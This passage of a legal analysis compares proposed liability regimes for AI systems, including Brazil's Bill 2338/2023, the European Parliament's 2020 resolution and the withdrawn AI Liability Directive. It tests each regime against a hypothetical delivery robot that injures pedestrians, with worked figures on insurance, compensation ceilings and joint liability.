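Even with a ceiling, insurers would struggle to price the risk. They normally use past claims to estimate how often accidents happen and what they cost, but a new kind of robot has few or no past claims. Suppose 1,000 delivery robots operate for a year without a serious accident, and each such accident would cost the insurer €500,000. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the true rate could still be as high as about three accidents per 1,000 robots a year. The expected cost per robot could therefore be anything from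 almost nothing to about €1,500 a year, before adding expenses and profit.

More years of operation on the pavement would narrow that range, but each major update makes earlier claims data less relevant because it changes how the robot behaves. Insurance also relies on claims being independent of one another, as they usually are when human drivers make mistakes, but a bad update can introduce the same fault across the whole fleet overnight. A ceiling on each claim would not protect an insurer from several hundred claims in the same week.

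These difficulties partly support Matos's first position. If the law requires cover that insurers will not sell at an affordable price, small businesses may have to stop using AI systems that are reasonably safe. Making insurance optional, however, would leave victims unprotected against the defendants least able to pay. A legislature could instead require insurance for the most dangerous systems first, set modest minimum cover and have the fund pay more of the early losses.

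### Brazil's bill as a model

Barbosa's 2024 paper discusses the original article 27 of Brazil's Bill 2338/2023. In December 2024, the Brazilian Senate passed a rewritten version of the bill that dropped article 27's separate liability regime and largely left liability to the existing civil and consumer codes. The original text is still a useful example of how a legislature might draft the rule she wants.

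Article 27 obliged any supplier or operator of an AI system to compensate in full for any damage the system caused, however autonomous it was. Suppliers and operators were liable without fault if the system was high-risk or posed an "excessive risk". The bill banned excessive-risk systems, such as those that use subliminal techniques to induce people to harm themselves. For all other systems, the bill presumed fault. Its high-risk list included autonomous vehicles that could endanger people's physical integrity, so the delivery robot would probably have qualified as high-risk.

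A defendant could escape liability by proving that it had not put the system into circulation, used it or profited from it. It could also prove that the damage was caused solely by the victim, a third party or an unforeseeable external event. A developer could not escape liability merely by showing that it had tested the robot carefully.

Barbosa praises the strict rule but objects to limiting each defendant's liability "to the extent of their participation in the damage", because a court may be unable to measure the shares and because a business may have taken on the risk without having helped cause the accident.

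Suppose one of the pedestrians has losses of 90,000 reais, and a separate firm supplied the update. A court that cannot determine how much each party contributed to the harm might hold the developer, the updating firm and the delivery company liable for a third each. If the updating firm is bankrupt, the pedestrian receives only 60,000 reais. Under the joint liability Barbosa favours, the pedestrian could collect the full 90,000 from the delivery company, which would then have to seek contributions from the others and bear the risk of the bankruptcy.

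The limit is also in tension with the duty to repair the damage in full. A court could have reconciled the two by treating participation as relevant only to how the defendants shared the compensation among themselves. Article 27 would then have come close to what Barbosa proposes.

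## Her assessment of the European Parliament's October 2020 resolution

The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) proposed a similar approach three years before the Brazilian bill. It combines strict liability for the most dangerous AI systems with presumed fault for the rest. Barbosa calls it an important step but has reservations about its legal craftsmanship.

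The resolution was a non-binding request for the Commission to propose EU legislation, which the Parliament cannot formally do itself. Members adopted it by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to the Parliament's summary, and attached a complete draft regulation of 15 articles.

### Two rules for operators

The draft regulation deals with frontend and backend operators. A frontend operator has some control over the risk of an AI system and benefits from its operation, as the delivery company does. A backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and supplies data and essential support. The Parliament compared an operator's control with that of a car owner.

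The robot's developer sends out updates like a backend operator, but it also made the robot. Under article 11, a backend operator that is also the producer is liable under product liability law instead. The two injured pedestrians would therefore bring their strict liability claim against the delivery company, and would have to prove a defect to recover from the developer.

Under the draft, operators of high-risk systems are liable without fault. A system is high-risk if it works autonomously and has a significant potential to harm people at random, beyond what anyone can reasonably expect. The preamble contrasts people on a public square with patients in surgery, who have usually agreed to the system's use. A robot on a crowded pavement looks more like the first case, but a court could not classify it as high-risk itself, because the Commission would keep an exhaustive list of such systems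 and review it at least every six months. The adopted text left the list blank, so the example rests on the assumption that the Commission would have included delivery robots.

The company could not then avoid liability by proving that it took every care or that the robot acted on its own. It would not be liable if force majeure caused the accident or, under article 10, if the victim alone was to blame. It would also have to carry liability insurance up to the draft's ceilings, and the pedestrians would have 30 years to sue.

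For all other systems, the draft presumes that the operator was at fault. Operators can rebut this by proving that someone activated the system without their knowledge despite reasonable precautions. They can also prove that they chose a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and regularly installed all available updates. According to Torres, the Portuguese jurist Joana Ribeiro de Faria thinks these four steps are enough. Torres argues that the operator must also not have been at fault in the actual circumstances. On his reading, a company that took all four steps but ignored a passer-by's warning about a faulty wheel might still be liable, while Faria's reading might excuse it.

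Even here, the operator cannot use the system's autonomy as an excuse. Antunes concludes that this makes the rule stricter than an ordinary presumption of fault. On his reading, when the system acted autonomously, a careless operator cannot argue that the damage would have happened anyway. If the company had skipped an update that would not have prevented the swerve, it would still have to pay.

An operator of an unlisted system must also pay for damage caused by a third party who tampered with it, if that person cannot be traced or has no money. Barbosa describes this as strict liability for someone else's act and a highly exceptional guarantee within a fault-based rule. If careless security let the third party in, the operator could be liable even without this guarantee.

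The high-risk chapter has no equivalent rule on hackers. Antunes notes that the draft seems to use "force majeure" broadly enough to include human acts as well as natural events. If a hacker's attack qualified, the operator of a listed robot might escape a claim that the operator of a less dangerous system would have to pay, which the Parliament can hardly have intended.

### Ceilings, shares and the €500 threshold

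For high-risk systems, article 5 limits compensation to €2 million for death or injury, and to €1 million for damage to property or for significant immaterial harm that results in a verifiable economic loss. These limits apply to the total compensation for a single operation of a system, however many people it harms. If the claims exceed the limit, each victim's payment is reduced proportionally.

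Suppose the robot's swerve causes one pedestrian losses of €1.5 million and the other losses of €1 million. Together they have lost €2.5 million, so each receives 80% of their claim:

| | Loss | Payment | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pedestrian | €1.5 million | €1.2 million | €0.3 million |
| Second pedestrian | €1 million | €0.8 million | €0.2 million |
| Total | €2.5 million | €2 million | €0.5 million |

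If the robot had injured ten people with losses of €1 million each, they would have received only €200,000 apiece.

Within the scheme, only a compensation fund could cover the missing €0.5 million, and the draft does not create one. Its preamble encourages member states to set up temporary funds for exceptional cases, such as mass accidents, in which compensation "significantly exceeds" the ceilings. It is unclear whether losses 25% above the ceiling would qualify. The preamble also suggests funds for harm from systems that lack insurance because the Commission has not yet classified them as high-risk. The Parliament rejected a publicly financed fund at EU level.

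The pedestrians could still sue the developer if the robot was defective. But the draft's list of other claims victims may bring against an operator omits ordinary negligence, so the pedestrians might be unable to recover more than the ceiling even if they proved that the delivery company was careless.

For unlisted systems, national law determines the amount of compensation. If the robot were unlisted and the company could not rebut the presumption of fault, the pedestrians could recover the full €2.5 million under Portuguese law. People injured by the more dangerous kind of system would have an easier claim but might receive less money.

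In the official text, the €500 threshold applies only to property damage and qualifying immaterial harm, and only if the victim also has a contractual claim against the operator. Torres's statement that victims receive nothing for damage below €500 is therefore too broad. A pedestrian with no contract could claim for a €300 phone, while a customer of the delivery company would have to rely on the contract. The figure is in square brackets because the Parliament wanted the Commission to revise it.

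Several operators of the same system are jointly liable. Suppose an outside firm ran the robot's navigation and counted as a backend operator. The pedestrians could collect the whole €2 million from the delivery company, which could seek a contribution only after paying them in full. Each operator's share depends on how much control it had over the risk. If the navigation firm had 40% of the control, the company could recover €800,000 from it, but would bear that loss if the firm were insolvent. This rule is close to the joint liability that Barbosa favours, and avoids her objection to the Brazilian bill.

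### What Barbosa praises and criticises

Barbosa welcomes the Parliament's decision to drop the idea of making the machine itself liable. She also approves of pairing compulsory insurance with liability based on risk. Under the draft, operators are liable because of the risk that the legislature has assessed for different kinds of system, not merely because they caused harm.

Torres adds that compensation funds have a subsidiary role, a view Antunes also finds in her 2020 article. But the resolution's funds are optional and mostly meant for exceptional cases, so a fund that is a last resort in principle could still leave the pedestrians €0.5 million short.

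Barbosa criticises some of the legal formulations for lacking rigour, including the treatment of unlawfulness, which matters when liability depends on fault. She does not elaborate in her 2024 article, but Antunes explains a problem of this kind. The draft confuses the violation of a right with the damage that follows from it, because it counts immaterial harm only if the harm costs the victim money.

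If the robot's camera streamed a passer-by's face online and strangers ridiculed her for weeks, but she lost no income, the draft would give her no claim, however much she suffered. Antunes finds this incomprehensible, since violations of personality rights often cause serious distress. The Portuguese translation makes the problem worse by calling such harm *danos não patrimoniais* (non-pecuniary damage), which does not depend on economic loss under Portuguese law.

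The problem may be smaller for unlisted systems. Torres reports that Barbosa would let courts apply article 496 of the Civil Code, which covers non-pecuniary damage, because the draft leaves the extent of compensation to national law. A pedestrian injured by an unlisted robot could then claim for pain as well as medical bills and lost earnings.

Barbosa also finds that the resolution barely addresses causation. The draft requires an AI system to have caused the harm, but sets no test for causation. A court would need one if, for example, a doctor read a diagnostic program's wrong answer and then made the same mistake. Torres reports a related complaint from the law professor Elsa Vaz de Sequeira, who thinks article 11 does not clearly settle cases in which several people broke the rules and nobody can tell whose breach caused the damage.

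In Barbosa's view, the expert group behind the proposal still relied on cause and effect. The group would have reversed the burden of proving causation when someone broke a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. In other cases, a court could have eased the burden by considering, for example, how likely the technology was to have contributed. Barbosa would ask whose sphere of risk covers the harm, so the burden of proof would matter less.

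### Article 10 and the victim's contribution

Article 10 reduces an operator's liability if the victim's actions also caused the harm and removes it if the victim was solely to blame. Barbosa says this agrees with her own proposal, under which a court compares the defendant's sphere of risk with the victim's. She concedes that the article remains tied to a strict idea of causation, but thinks it leaves room for her interpretation.

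If the second pedestrian stepped backwards into the robot's path while filming it, both her step and the robot's swerve may have been necessary for the accident. Both would then be causes under a but-for test, but the court could not use that test to decide how much to deduct. It would need another standard, and could ask how far the injury falls within a risk she took herself.

Suppose the court attributes a quarter of her injury to her, reducing her claim to €750,000. If it makes this reduction before applying the ceiling, she receives about €667,000. The first pedestrian's payment rises from €1.2 million to about €1.33 million, because the claims on the same €2 million now add up to less.

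But article 10 does not require Barbosa's theory. Torres compares its scope with that of articles 570 and 571 of the Portuguese Civil Code, which already deal with fault by the victim and by people for whom the victim is responsible. Courts can apply such rules by comparing how careless each side was. Article 10 is compatible with imputation, but it is weak evidence that the Parliament had moved towards it.

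### Sousa Antunes's objections

Antunes rejects the draft's basic division between high-risk systems and the rest. AI systems are generally connected, dependent on outside data and vulnerable to hackers, so he sees reason for a general rule of strict liability for their operators. Car owners and manufacturers are strictly liable even if their particular car or product is fairly safe. He also relies on the Parliament's own principle that victims deserve the same protection whether or not AI caused the harm.

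Antunes suspects that the Parliament was mainly protecting a young industry. It justified the division by the need for a proportionate approach, especially towards small businesses. It also acknowledged that the highly autonomous technology it had in mind was still very rare, so he concluded that fault would govern most claims for now.

His comparison with products is better than the one with cars, since product liability covers garden chairs and power tools alike. But product liability requires a defect, whereas making every AI operator strictly liable would make the user of a harmless translation program liable for damage even if the program had no defect. Barbosa's preference for distinguishing between systems therefore seems reasonable, provided the classification is reliable.

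Barbosa criticises the later European model for relying on the Commission to classify systems as high-risk, and the 2020 draft has the same weakness. A company could put a dangerous new robot on the pavement months before the Commission listed it. The Parliament saw this problem and asked for strict liability when an unassessed system causes repeated serious incidents, but the draft regulation contains no article to that effect.

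Antunes accepts that compulsory insurance needs limits on compensation, but he also objects that the Parliament set them with individual injuries in mind, even though it considered the number of possible victims when it defined high risk. He suggests limits that rise with the number of people harmed, much as the Portuguese Civil Code sets different limits for individual and collective transport. This would help the ten pedestrians who had to share €2 million.

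Antunes would also give compensation funds a much larger role. Insurance pays only if someone is liable, so victims still have to prove that the conditions of liability are met. For high-risk systems, he would have social security or an independent fund compensate victims without that proof. AI operators would finance the payments, and ordinary liability rules would determine how those who caused the harm share the cost.

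The plan largely avoids Barbosa's complaint about funds, because a careless operator could still have to pay in the second stage. But whoever set the operators' contributions would have as little accident data as insurers do.

### The Commission's fault-based proposal

On 28 September 2022, instead of adopting the Parliament's model, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that kept liability based on fault and changed the rules of evidence. According to Barbosa, two of the Commission's reasons were that national legal traditions differed and that the kinds of AI product that might justify strict liability were not yet widely available. The directive would have set only minimum rules, so Portugal could still have introduced strict liability itself.

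The proposal would have allowed courts to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. It also contained a presumption of causation, which a defendant could rebut. Before a court could presume that the defendant's fault had led to the system's output, or to its failure to produce one, three conditions had to hold:

1. The defendant was at fault, having breached a duty meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
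2. It was reasonably likely that this fault had influenced the system's output or its failure to produce one.
3. The claimant had shown that the output or failure caused the damage.

If the delivery company had failed to monitor the robot as its instructions required, the pedestrians might have met all three conditions, but the presumption would not have applied if the company had performed every duty. For high-risk systems, the presumption also did not apply if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove causation.

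Barbosa asks what is left to presume once the claimant has shown that the output caused the damage. Torres considers this a good question, but the proposal does leave something to presume. The pedestrians would have to prove that the swerve injured them, and the court would presume that the poor monitoring led to the swerve.

She also argues, more persuasively, that the proposal confuses the purpose of a duty with an estimate of probability and with the difficulty of proof. On her theory, it should be enough that the duty to monitor exists partly to prevent such injuries. Torres likewise finds it odd that a claimant must show that a causal link is likely before a court will presume one. Engineers who cannot explain the swerve may also be unable to say how likely better monitoring would have been to prevent it.

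Torres considers the Commission's approach a step backwards for victims and prefers the 2020 resolution. In *Non-contractual liability applicable to artificial intelligence*, Antunes (2023) also argued that adjusting fault-based liability was not enough, and again called for compensation funds for injuries from high-risk systems.

### Withdrawal and the 2025 study

The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a page that tracks the proposal, reports that discussions stopped until the EU had adopted the AI Act. The Commission sent an updated text in July 2024, and that September a study for the Parliament recommended replacing the directive with a broader regulation on software liability. In May 2025, by contrast, the Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary. The Commission had already announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw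 the proposal, and it formally did so in October 2025.

Barbosa's objections to the presumption therefore concern a text that never became law. Her larger complaint, that the EU had not made AI operators strictly liable, still applied after that text failed.

The Parliament's legal affairs committee had meanwhile commissioned another study, published on 24 July 2025. Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, recommends strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single responsible operator, to keep national laws from diverging. According to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*, the study finds both the revised product liability directive and the withdrawn proposal inadequate. It uses the AI Act's definition of high risk, which also includes threats to fundamental rights, so strict liability would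 cover a different group of systems from the one the Parliament had in mind in 2020.

The recommendation was not new. In an earlier study for the same committee, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, Bertolini (2020) proposed strict liability for whoever can best control and manage a technology's risk, making that party the "single entry point for litigation".

Bertolini and Barbosa agree on strict liability but differ on whom victims should be able to sue. If a single operator were responsible, victims would know where to send their claim, and one insurer could cover the risk. Barbosa's joint liability would give victims a second defendant if the first could not pay, but it would also lead to more disputes among businesses over who finally pays, and possibly to two insurance policies for the same accident.
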